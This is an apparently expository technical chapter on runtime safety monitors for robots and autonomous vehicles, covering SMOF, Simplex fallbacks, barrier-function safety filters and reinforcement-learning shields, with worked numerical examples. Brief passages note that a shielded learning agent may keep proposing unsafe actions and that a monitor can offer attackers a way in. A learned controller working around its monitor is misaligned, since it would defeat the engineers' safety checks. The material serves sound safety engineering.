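KUKA's robot is a mobile platform with an arm and a gripper, intended to carry objects around a factory alongside workers. One invariant is that the arm must not be extended while the platform is above a certain speed. Three speed classes and two arm positions give six states, one of which is catastrophic.

If the monitor can only apply the platform's brakes, it has to brake whenever the speed enters the margin, even if the arm is folded, because the arm might extend just as the speed passes the limit. This makes the catastrophic state unreachable, but it also prevents the robot from reaching the harmless state of driving fast with its arm folded. Switching to simple permissiveness doesn't help, because the robot can't reach that harmless state even from its initial state.

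A second intervention, locking the folded arm, solves the problem.

| State | With brakes only | With brakes and arm lock |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, arm folded | No intervention | No intervention |
| Slow, arm extended | No intervention | No intervention |
| Within margin, arm folded | Brake | Lock arm |
| Within margin, arm extended | Brake | Brake |
| Fast, arm folded | Unreachable | Lock arm |
| Fast, arm extended (catastrophic) | Unreachable | Unreachable |

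The robot can now drive fast with its arm folded and use its arm at low speed. Locking the arm at higher speeds also makes the braking reliable, because the robot can then enter the fourth state only from a low speed, a condition the brakes need in order to work in time.

To add the extra intervention, engineers may have to fit a new actuator or make an existing one reliable enough for a safety function. If the robot never needs to drive that fast, the brakes alone may be the better choice.

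### When the hazard is part of the job

The Sterela robot has a harder version of this problem. To measure a light, it must pass its sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamp, which a collision monitor classifies as an obstacle. If the monitor could only trigger a full stop, the robot would halt at its first lamp and stay there, because neither the robot nor the lamp would move.

Masson and Sterela's engineers needed a new observation and a new intervention. The original laser scanners were at the bottom of the platform and could not distinguish a lamp, which fits under the sensor arm, from a person, who does not. They can be distinguished with a third scanner on the arm, because an obstacle that only the lower scanners detect must be low. The new intervention restricts turning to the right, the side where the lamps are. The final strategy stops the robot when a tall obstacle is near and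 restricts its turning when a low one is near or under the arm. The monitor therefore intervenes the whole time the robot is measuring lights.

The strategy assumes that low obstacles never move. This is reasonable on a closed runway but could be badly wrong in a place like the shopping centre where the security robot hit a toddler lying on the ground. The model also excludes collisions from behind. Because the robot has four-wheel steering and can turn on the spot, it needed two more invariants that restrict reversing and sharp turns, so that it would not hit something outside its field of view.

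### Three aids for a failed search

Before Masson's work, an engineer whose model had no satisfactory strategy learned little about why. The cause could be a missing sensor, a missing intervention or a demand for too much permissiveness. Masson proposed methods for diagnosing the problem, tuning permissiveness and suggesting interventions.

The diagnosis takes a strategy that is safe but not permissive, lists the states it makes unreachable, and then finds the interventions responsible. For a warning state w, an intervention i and a state s, it tests

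EF(w ∧ i) ⇒ EF(w ∧ i ∧ EX(EF s)),

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". If the system can reach w with i active, it must be able to do so and still have a way to s from the next step onwards. Applied to the collision invariant with brakes only, the diagnosis found 89 states that the robot could not reach from everywhere. Some it could not reach at all, namely those in which it is moving with a lamp under its arm. That is the robot's whole job, so the strategy was useless. The same diagnosis for the KUKA arm found only one lost state, driving fast with the arm folded, which the robot may well not need.

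The diagnosis also uses a logic solver called z3 to simplify the rules, because SMOF's raw output consists of long lists of numbered states. Even short lists are easy to get wrong. Masson and colleagues' sample strategy for the arm seems to have its two interventions swapped, so the monitor would lock the arm only when it is already extended. Under the model's precondition for the lock, locking the arm then would have no effect.

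Tuned permissiveness requires the robot to remain able to perform a list of functions, rather than to reach every non-catastrophic state. For the KUKA arm, Masson listed cruising, moving slowly, folding the arm and extending it. The formula becomes AG(EF req), where "req" describes a set of states, at least one of which must stay reachable. The search then found both the strategy that uses only the brakes and the one that uses the lock. If the search still finds no strategy, the engineer can require less (moving slowly rather than cruising), accept that an intervention may end a function until a person steps in, or drop the function. None of these changes weakens the safety property, and each leaves a record of what the robot has lost.

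Weakening the safety property is riskier, but it happened in the KUKA project. Another invariant forbade tilting a gripped box too far, because the boxes were open and parts could fall out. No safe strategy existed, because the monitor could only brake the arm's rotation and could not stop the robot from gripping a box when the gripper was already tilted. The industrial partner agreed to apply the invariant only outside the storage area, where parts would have farther to fall. The original requirement could also be kept by letting the monitor lock the gripper.

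Suggested interventions are meant to find such alternatives systematically. The method starts from what Masson calls a magical intervention, which removes only the transition into the catastrophic state. For the arm, this would mean letting speed and arm position vary freely except in one combination. Controlling both variables together would be too complicated to trust, so the method splits the intervention into ones that act on single variables, such as preventing the speed from rising or the arm from extending. The engineer deletes any that cannot be built and adds realistic delays to the rest. When given only the brakes, the method rediscovered the arm lock. For the tilted box, it started with no interventions and found the gripper lock.

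These results are encouraging, but they come from two small examples whose answers were already known. Masson implemented the other two aids but worked through the algorithms by hand.

### Rules that conflict

The tilted box example also produced an odd strategy, in which the monitor opens the gripper and drops the box to prevent excessive tilting. This satisfies the tilt invariant but violates another, that the robot must not drop boxes. SMOF models each invariant separately to keep the models small, so the tilt model does not rule this strategy out.

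Masson cites an example from Alexander and colleagues (2009) in which a car has one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. Each rule is sensible on its own, but in dense traffic both can apply at once.

SMOF's last step merges the models built for each invariant. The speed invariant for the Sterela robot uses three speed classes and the collision invariant uses only "stopped" and "moving", so the merged model has four speed classes: stopped, moving below the margin, within the margin, and above the limit. An intervention that one rule triggers takes effect in every model that includes it. For each pair of incompatible interventions i and j, NuSMV checks AG ¬(i ∧ j), which means that the two are never active together. It also checks permissiveness again, since one rule may block states that another allowed.

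The model checker easily detects direct contradictions, such as raising and lowering the same variable. Engineers have to list less obvious incompatible pairs themselves, and any pair they miss goes unchecked. The Sterela strategies passed, but this was not a demanding test because their interventions all slow, stop or restrict the robot. Conflicts are more likely in a machine that sometimes has to accelerate or swerve to stay safe, or one that can cause harm by stopping.

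Some interventions have to happen at the same time. If a person approaches while a lamp is beside the robot, the monitor must both stop the robot and restrict its turning, because the lamp may be closer than the braking distance.

### What the proofs leave out

A strategy that passes every check is correct for the model, and the model covers only hazards that somebody foresaw. Guide words make the search for hazards systematic, but they apply only to what the diagrams contain. HAZOP-UML is intended for operational hazards, and Masson leaves others, such as electric shocks and sharp edges, to different methods.

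The monitor can enforce only rules about variables it can observe. When its observations are too coarse, the monitor has to intervene earlier than necessary, which makes it less permissive.

Dividing continuous quantities into classes keeps the models manageable, but adding detail rapidly increases the number of possible strategies. Masson's first collision model had a single obstacle with no size and contained 16 warning states. A more realistic version, with several obstacles occupying zones around the robot, had 94. With two interventions, that allows 4⁹⁴ possible strategies, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶. The more thorough search did not finish in a realistic time. A faster one finished in four minutes but missed the solution that existed. Masson wrote the strategy by hand, based on the simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and universally permissive. Checking a strategy is far easier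 than finding one, so writing strategies by hand and checking them with such tools may be the practical approach to large problems.

The zone model also needs constraints to express facts that are obvious to people, such as that an obstacle must pass through a neighbouring zone before it can be beside the robot. The proof does not cover a person who steps out from behind a parked vehicle and may seem to skip the neighbouring zone. It also does not cover brake failure, because an intervention in SMOF always works if its preconditions hold. Masson leaves probabilities of success and the differing costs of interventions to future work.

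### From safety documents to monitors

SMOF's rules depend on the present state and at most the one before it. That is enough for speed limits and forbidden zones, but some requirements concern the order of events over a whole task. A drone landing on a ship might have to match the ship's course, hold its position above the deck and only then descend. Each state could be acceptable by itself even if the drone skipped a step or did the steps in the wrong order.

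*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) addresses requirements of this kind for unmanned aircraft. It starts from aviation regulations and standards and relates them to properties that a monitor can check, including temporal, statistical and spatial ones. To describe whole tasks, it introduces temporal behaviour trees. Ordinary behaviour trees are a common way to program robots. Their branches determine the order in which the robot tries actions and what it does if one fails. The temporal version combines this structure with formulas about how signals change over time, written in languages such as signal temporal logic. Since many robots already run on behaviour trees, engineers can add monitoring to an existing program without describing the task again.

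The tree structure also helps after a failure. Schirmer's trace segmentation divides a flight log into stretches and matches each one to a part of the specification, so an engineer can see which part of the task went wrong. Trace repair finds a minimal change to the log that would have made it satisfy the specification. He tried both on automated landings on a ship's deck. Both methods need a complete log, so they help improve a system between flights but cannot stop a bad landing. For use in the air, he built and flight-tested separate tools, including monitors that check whether a drone stays within its permitted area.

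Engineers who start from safety documents begin with hazards that other people have already found, whereas a team using SMOF begins with its own diagrams. Schirmer also describes the automatic translation from specification to monitor as formally proven, which removes the errors a programmer could make when implementing the rules. A faulty specification would still produce a faulty monitor, and regulations written for pilots may barely cover the mistakes a neural network makes.

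## How does a verified fallback bound an unverified controller?

A SMOF model sorts speed and distance into a few classes. Control engineers instead keep these quantities continuous and use the equations of motion to calculate whether a particular fallback can still prevent a violation. The primary controller may continue as long as the fallback can do so.

A car approaching a wall can illustrate most of the method. The car is 14.75 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 11 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Every 0.5 seconds, its computer chooses an acceleration and holds it until the next choice. The primary controller, which might be a neural network, now requests an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the monitor must decide whether to allow it.

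### The states from which the car can still stop

The constraint set contains every state that currently satisfies the safety constraints. In the earlier car example, the state is the car's distance d from the wall and its speed v, and the only constraint is that d must not fall below zero. At two feet from the wall and 100 miles per hour, the car is still in this set, although it will crash in about 14 milliseconds.

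The safe set excludes such states. Under full braking the car needs v² ÷ (2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop, so it can stop in time from every state in which

h = d − v²/10 ≥ 0.

The quantity h is the spare stopping distance. At 11 metres per second the car needs 12.1 metres, so h is 2.65 metres.

A set is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The set of states with h ≥ 0 is forward invariant under full braking, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance then shrink at the same rate, so the spare 2.65 metres stays constant until the car stops. The constraint set is not forward invariant under any controller, since some of its states lead to a crash however hard the car brakes.

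Which states count as safe depends on the fallback, as Hobbs and colleagues stress. If the designers limited the fallback to braking at 3 m/s² for passenger comfort, the car would need 20.2 metres to stop and could not stop in time. The viability kernel is the largest set that any available control can make forward invariant. Outside it, no fallback can keep the system safe. This car cannot steer, so full braking is its best fallback, and the states with h ≥ 0 make up the whole viability kernel.

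For most machines, engineers can compute only part of the kernel. They can safely use any part that the fallback keeps the system inside, but a small part makes the monitor intervene needlessly. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes early self-driving prototypes that took the exit ramp when they could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway.

### Switching to the fallback

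Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A dissertation by Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with the task of sorting a list. Engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove that a fast one is. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and they set a timer. A verified checker then tests in a single pass whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct no matter what does the fast sorting, even if it is a person.

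A control command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether the command is the right one. Sha therefore uses a weaker test, in which the monitor predicts the state the command would produce and accepts the command if the fallback could still recover from that state. A pointless command can pass this test.

If the monitor accepted the car's request, the car would travel 11 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.75 metres in the next half-second. It would then be 9.0 metres from the wall, moving at 12 metres per second, and would need 14.4 metres to stop. So the monitor rejects the request, and the fallback controller brakes fully. The car stops after 2.2 seconds with 2.65 metres to spare.

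Checking one period ahead is enough to keep the car safe indefinitely, provided it starts in the safe set. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the fallback will still work from there, and the monitor can repeat the check. If it is not, the fallback takes over from the present state, which the previous check ensured was in the safe set. Checking only the present state would not be enough. The car is safe now, so the monitor would accept the request, and half a second later the car would be 5.4 metres short.

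Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws Boeing developed for the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Confidence in the secondary controller came largely from the control laws' more than 25 years in service, so "verified" can cover more than mathematical proof. For a formal guarantee, Sha requires engineers to show that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the assumed faults.

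### Handing control back

A Simplex monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the unverified controller. An unlatched monitor returns it as soon as the condition that triggered the switch clears. A latched monitor leaves the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed delay, a particular state or a person's approval. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

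Whether the monitor latches matters if the primary controller keeps requesting an acceleration of 2 m/s². A latched monitor that brakes until the car stops leaves it 2.65 m from the wall. An unlatched one brakes for two seconds, until the car is moving at 1 m/s with 2.75 m left. The car could then accelerate for half a second and still stop in time, so the monitor allows it. The car speeds up, brakes to a halt, creeps forward again and comes to rest 0.2 m from the wall. It stays in the safe set throughout, but the ride would be unpleasant.

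Hobbs and colleagues call this rapid alternation "chatter" and warn that it can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment. Engineers can reduce it by requiring more spare distance to release the brakes than to apply them, or by blending the two controllers' commands near the edge of the safe set.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and then give control back, from reversionary controllers, which keep control and complete the remaining tasks with lower performance. A reversionary controller must be able to do those tasks, so it is likely to be more complicated and harder to verify than a controller that only brakes.

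### Changing the command as little as possible

Full braking is more than the car needs in this half-second. A safety filter instead looks for the acceptable command closest to the one requested. If the car holds an acceleration u for 0.5 seconds, it will be 9.25 − 0.125u metres from the wall and moving at 11 + 0.5u metres per second. The predicted state is therefore safe if

9.25 − 0.125u ≥ (11 + 0.5u)²/10.

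The highest acceleration that satisfies this is about −2.45 m/s², or roughly half braking. The car then needs all of the remaining 9.56 metres to stop. If the primary controller still commands acceleration, the filter has to brake fully from then on, and the car stops just as it touches the wall. The filter minimises its change to the controller's command one period at a time, which does not necessarily give the gentlest journey.

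Hsu and colleagues state that if engineers know the largest safe set, a perfect filter exists. This filter passes every command that keeps the system in the set and replaces every other command with one that does. Designers can then optimise the primary controller for its task alone. A Simplex monitor with the same safe set would intervene on the same commands as the filter, but the strength of its response would differ.

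Most filters of this kind use a control barrier function. This is a function such as h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is any continuous function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. For the car, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/5). If the engineer chooses α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes

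u ≤ 5 × (2 × 2.65 ÷ 11 − 1) ≈ −2.59 m/s².

The filter then chooses the command u that minimises (u − u_des)², where u_des is the requested command, subject to the barrier condition and the physical limits of the brakes and engine. For this car, the answer is the lower of the request and the bound. A machine with several motors needs a solver for quadratic programs, a standard class of optimisation problem. The method also requires equations of motion in which the command appears linearly.

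| Response | Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance after 0.5 s (m) | Speed after 0.5 s (m/s) | Needed to stop (m) | Spare (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the request | +2.00 | 9.00 | 12.00 | 14.40 | −5.40 |
| Simplex | −5.00 | 9.88 | 8.50 | 7.23 | 2.65 |
| Filter, predicted state | −2.45 | 9.56 | 9.78 | 9.56 | 0.00 |
| Filter, barrier condition | −2.59 | 9.57 | 9.70 | 9.42 | 0.16 |

The distance to the wall would not work as h, because it falls at the rate v whatever the acceleration is at that instant. The command u then drops out of the condition, and the filter has nothing to adjust. In every state of the safe set, at least one available command must also satisfy the condition. Full braking always does so for this car, because it keeps h constant. If the engineer had calculated h for brakes of 8 m/s², the car would reach states where the filter needed more braking than the car had. Hobbs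 and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for cases where the optimisation has no solution.

Within limits, the choice of α is a matter of preference. A steeper α makes the filter act later and harder. With α(h) = 4h, the bound is only −0.18 m/s², which would be acceptable if the filter recalculated continuously. But this car holds each command for half a second, after which it would have 9.27 metres left and need 11.90 to stop, so it would crash. The mathematics is correct for continuous time but doesn't account for this delay, which is why Hsu and colleagues caution engineers to check what happens between time steps.

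The Robotarium, a laboratory whose small wheeled robots outsiders can program over the internet, uses a barrier-function filter to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that its operators could not realistically verify every visitor's code and wanted to change each experiment as little as possible. Full braking would also have protected the robots, but it would have ruined many experiments.

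### A formula or a simulation

The car's monitor uses an explicit safe set, defined by a formula for h that was worked out in advance. An implicit safe set has no formula. Instead, the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state and accepts a request only if the simulation stays within the constraints and ends in a backup set, a small set of states in which the system can remain safely for as long as necessary. In this case it would simulate full braking from 9.0 metres at 12 metres per second, find that the car hits the wall at about 7.3 metres per second, and reject the request. For a car, the backup set can consist of stationary states. An aeroplane cannot stop, so its engineers may use a circle that it can fly repeatedly, and a spacecraft may have a safe orbit.

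Either type of safe set, implicit or explicit, works with either type of intervention, Simplex or filter. Auto GCAS is an implicit Simplex system, and the Robotarium has an explicit filter. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) applies all four combinations to a docking task with velocity limits. In a simulated car-and-wall problem with ten updates a second, Hobbs and colleagues found that the two Simplex versions behaved almost identically and that the two filters were slightly more cautious because of α.

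In practice, the choice depends mostly on what engineers can calculate. Checking a formula is fast, but finding a good one is hard for a complicated machine. A simulation needs only a model and a fallback, and engineers can update it more easily when the machine or its surroundings change. Its predictions become less reliable further into the future. It also checks only a finite number of moments. If it checks every half-second, a machine moving at 12 metres per second travels 6 metres between checks, so the simulation could miss a narrow obstacle.

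An implicit monitor checks its fallback at runtime, so the fallback does not have to be verified in advance. Suppose a complicated planner proposes a new escape trajectory in every period. The monitor accepts the primary controller's command only if it has a trajectory to follow afterwards that passes a safety check. If the planner then fails or proposes something dangerous, the system follows the last trajectory that passed. Hobbs and colleagues note that the planner can therefore be a black box, as long as the check is verified.

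### Room for disturbances

These calculations treat the car's response to a command as exactly predictable, but a slope, a gust of wind or worn brakes can change it. Engineers therefore add a disturbance to the equations and assume only that it stays within stated bounds, which is a form of the model non-determinism described earlier. The system is robustly safe if the fallback works for every disturbance within those bounds.

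Suppose a disturbance can push the car towards the wall with up to 0.5 m/s². The brakes are then guaranteed to slow the car by only 4.5 m/s², so it needs 13.4 metres to stop and has 1.3 metres to spare. If the push can reach 1 m/s², the car needs 15.1 metres but has only 14.75, so it is no longer in the safe set, even though its position and speed are the same. The highest safe speed at this distance falls from 12.1 m/s with no disturbance to 11.5 m/s with the smaller one and 10.9 m/s with the larger.

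With a possible push of 0.5 m/s², the filter based on the predicted state also has to command −3.84 m/s² rather than −2.45. A barrier-function filter has to satisfy its condition for infinitely many possible disturbances. But if the disturbance enters the equations linearly and its possible values form a shape with flat sides and corners, the filter needs to check only the corners. This car has two, the strongest push in each direction. An implicit monitor has to simulate a set of possible futures. Engineers usually enclose the set in a slightly larger box that a computer can calculate quickly, and the extra space makes the monitor more cautious.

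Designers have to choose the bounds on disturbances. Wider bounds are more likely to cover the disturbances that occur, but bounds wide enough to include everything would leave no safe set. An alternative is a probabilistic guarantee, which allows a small chance of failure under an assumed distribution of disturbances. Hsu and colleagues consider this suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worry about its use in cars. A car that always fails in some rare situation could pass as statistically safe, because the situation hardly affects the average.

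### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee fails when the model is wrong, as it did for the robot on the wet floor. If the car's brakes can slow it at only 4 m/s², the Simplex monitor brakes on time but the car still hits the wall at 1.7 m/s.

Wrong measurements also defeat this protection, and can even make the fallback itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation system must not be able to make Auto GCAS roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so separate checks prevent Auto GCAS from relying on a failed subsystem.

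Sometimes there is no viable fallback. Stopping is a poor choice on a railway crossing, and the safe set is empty for a machine that can neither stop nor carry on safely. Fallbacks for different limits can also conflict. An aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area may have a manoeuvre for each problem but none for both. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical violation first, as a pilot would, so it pulls the aircraft away from the ground even if that takes it out of the permitted area. A single system that considers all the limits together could find a better manoeuvre, but would cost more and take longer to develop.

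A guarantee also covers only the constraints someone has specified. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) inserted faults into a simulated car's high-level commands that could make it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or exceed its fuel budget. In 108 runs, a Simplex monitor for ordinary driving safety detected none of these faults. The car completed 44% of its missions with this monitor, the same as with no monitor, and 73% with one that predicted whether the mission could still succeed.

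This is hardly a defect in Simplex, because the baseline was not given constraints on checkpoints or fuel. An engineer could add a restricted area to the constraint set, just like the wall. Another monitor included the mission rules but checked only the present state, which is the same mistake as confusing the constraint set with the safe set. It detected 41% of the faults, yet the success rate remained at 44%, and Tsai and Hariri report that it often intervened after the mission was already in serious trouble.

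### Too many dimensions, and learned filters

The car's state has two variables. A computer that divides each into 100 steps can calculate the safe set numerically by examining 10,000 states. A drone's state has 12 variables, covering its position, orientation and rates of motion, so the same method would have to examine 10²⁴ states. More efficient methods exist, but Hobbs and colleagues say that methods for finding explicit safe sets do not generally scale to complex, high-dimensional systems, and that the resulting sets may be far smaller than necessary.

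A neural network can learn an approximation of the safe set, or a fallback policy, from simulated or recorded experience. Hsu and colleagues list several approaches, including reinforcement learning in which an adversary tries to make the robot fail. They warn that data-driven methods tend to lack well-understood guarantees and can fail catastrophically in unpredictable ways. If a network overestimates the car's spare distance by three metres, it will output a positive margin for some states from which a crash is inevitable. Engineers then have to justify the monitor with statistical evidence instead of a proof.

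Using a learned fallback is less risky than using a learned model to decide whether a command is safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter whose backup controller is a neural network that approximates an optimal policy. A simulation still checks whether the network's manoeuvre stays within the constraints and ends somewhere safe. A bad manoeuvre makes the monitor intervene more often than necessary, but does not cause it to accept a dangerous command, as long as the simulation is accurate.

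This protection is harder to provide for a robot that relies on cameras, because the simulation needs a starting state and the camera supplies only evidence about it. In the robust approach that Hsu and colleagues outline, the monitor tracks every state consistent with its observations. If the wall could be anywhere from 13 to 16 metres away, the monitor must assume 13, which leaves the car 0.9 metres to spare. The method works only if there is a known limit on the error in the camera's estimate. Such a limit seems hard to justify for a neural network interpreting images in unfamiliar surroundings.

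### A verified check on learned perception

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes Perception Simplex, which gives a self-driving car a separate, simpler safety layer. The car's main software uses machine learning to detect obstacles and plan a route. The safety layer detects obstacles using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and a classical geometric algorithm. Mathematical analysis shows that this algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If the main software misses an obstacle that the safety layer detects, the safety layer stops the car.

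This detection limit sets a speed limit. For example, if k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres, an obstacle half a metre high is certain to be detected at 20 metres. With the brakes from the earlier example and a reaction time of half a second, the car can travel at up to 11.9 metres per second and still stop in time. The guarantee does not cover lower obstacles at that range, and it assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

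Perception Simplex is also very cautious, because its safety layer has no lane information and may stop the car for something beside the road. The main software locates the lanes using machine learning, but Bansal and colleagues note that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using such unverifiable information. Their Synergistic Simplex allows the safety layer to use it under certain conditions.

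The safety layer is meant to catch faults in the learned obstacle detector. It may use the output of another learned function only if no data flows between that function and the detector, directly or indirectly, in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition. The layer may not use anything upstream of the detector, such as image cleanup, because a single fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues also exclude functions downstream of the detector, because using them would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

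Bansal and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a fault in the obstacle detector alone cannot cause a collision. Neither version of Simplex covers simultaneous faults in lane detection and obstacle detection. They show that the risk in this case is at least as high with Synergistic Simplex as with Perception Simplex, but no higher than with no safety layer. They call the increase marginal, but its size depends on how readily faults spread. Suppose a lane fault causes a failure by itself with probability 0.1, an undetected obstacle does so with probability 0.8, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5. The risk of failure is then 10% with Perception Simplex, 46% with Synergistic Simplex and 82% with no safety layer.

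The main question is how often the two faults occur together. The two functions use the same camera and LiDAR, which the proof's definition of independence allows, so glare or heavy rain might affect both at once. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. That is true, but a car that misjudges its lane can still stop for an obstacle under Perception Simplex, whereas it may not under Synergistic Simplex.

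When a plan violates a constraint, the safety layer can also report the constraint to the main software and request a new plan instead of braking at once. It checks the new plan before use. The proof treats the car's state as fixed during this exchange, but at 11 metres per second, the car travels 3.3 metres if the planner takes 0.3 seconds to respond. That is more than the 2.65 metres the car in the example had to spare. A real system would need a deadline for the new plan, like the timer in Sha's sorting example.

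Bansal and colleagues ran their main experiments in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, a learned driving agent. They recorded the agent's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car drove as if the road were still empty. They ran each of three configurations ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane. The safety layer braked for an obstacle in the car's lane, but Synergistic Simplex only released the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane.

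| Configuration | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Mean time for completed routes (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 |

The gain in permissiveness is large enough to be convincing even with ten runs. The safety result relies much more on the proof, since ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%. The experiments also assumed correct lane detection throughout, so they did not test the case where the new connection could cause harm.

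TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints, so the researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, nuPlan. There the car completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the safety layer had to brake. Nobody has yet tested both connections in the same car.

### When to do without a monitor

If a simple controller can meet the requirements, Hobbs and colleagues advise using it instead of runtime assurance. They also advise against adding a monitor if ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence in the primary controller, or if engineers can verify that controller exhaustively. They say the monitor may also be a needless complication if a failure would threaten neither safety nor the mission.

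Hobbs and colleagues would reserve a monitor for critical systems that need a complex or learned controller that nobody can certify by conventional means. They reason that a monitor adds cost, complexity and components that can fail, and increases the evidence required for certification. It can also give an attacker another way in, which is serious because the monitor can override everything else. A warehouse cart that follows a painted line at walking pace probably needs only a bumper switch that cuts the motor.

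## How can a monitor screen discrete decisions with uncertain outcomes?

A safety filter can turn a request for acceleration into half braking, but many decisions have no intermediate value. A valve is open or closed, and a car at a junction pulls out or stays put. The usual tool for monitoring such decisions is a shield, which sorts the available actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, even though the same action can have a different outcome each time.

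### A game against the environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a hot-water tank as an example. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A learning program operates the valve and tries to save energy, and nobody knows in advance what the program will do.

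The shield comes from treating this as a game between the controller and the environment. Each second, the environment may produce any flow that the model allows, and the controller opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if it ever breaks one of the rules. The winning region, which is the discrete counterpart of the safe set, contains the states from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does.

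A program finds the winning region by working backwards. It marks the states that break a rule, then repeatedly marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield blocks every action that could lead out of it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the time the marking takes grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

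When the tank's valve opens, water flows in for at least three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws any. The model treats a level above 99 litres as an overflow, so the shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Like the rule for the robot and the wall, these limits hold for any program that operates the valve.

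The shield's guarantees also hold only while the environment behaves as modelled. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model, such as a faulty valve letting 3 litres a second into the tank, as a win for the controller, so the shield no longer guarantees safety after such behaviour occurs.

### Before or after the decision

A preemptive shield gives the decision-maker a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets it choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Under the definitions of minimum interference in *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), a preemptive shield must offer every safe action, and a post-posed shield may change the choice only when safety would otherwise be at risk.

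The choice between a preemptive and a post-posed shield depends mostly on how much access the engineer has to the decision-maker. A preemptive shield needs a decision-maker that can accept a list of safe actions, and Könighofer and colleagues mention that several standard learning algorithms have versions that can. A post-posed shield also works with a controller that nobody can modify, but it has to choose a replacement for each unsafe action. Any safe action satisfies the proof, even one that is useless for the task, so Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker rank several actions and the shield take the first safe one. A decision layer that samples from a list of probabilities could use them to rank its actions with almost no extra computation.

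Replacing actions also affects training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. If it proposes an unsafe action and receives the reward for the safe replacement, it may learn to keep proposing the unsafe one. This does no harm while the shield is active, but it means the shield must stay in place after training. Penalizing the agent for each correction helps but does not guarantee that the trained agent will avoid unsafe actions.

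### Correcting for at most k steps

Shields were first developed for hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes shields meant to enforce a few critical rules on circuits too complex to verify. One example is a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass directly from one road to the other.

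Suppose the farm road has green and the controller wrongly turns both lights green. The shield can keep green for the farm road only, or turn both lights red. Both corrections obey the rules, but they lead to different states, and the shield cannot determine which one matches the controller's intended output. Bloem and colleagues therefore have the shield track every state that a correct output could have led to, and narrow these down as more outputs arrive.

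The shield's output may differ from the controller's for at most k consecutive steps after a violation. In one test, the researchers planted a bug that occasionally switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red on both roads for one step and allowed the highway's green light at the next, so k was 1. If it had kept the farm road green instead, it would have needed a second correction. For some specifications no finite k exists, because one wrong guess can make the shield's output differ permanently from that of a controller that makes no further mistakes.

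A second violation during the correction period puts the shield permanently into a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the controller's output. This design assumes that violations are rare. That may not hold for a learned decision layer, which can make the same mistake many times in a row, as the driving agents that failed at blocked roads showed. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that restarts the count after each violation, which seems better for such a system.

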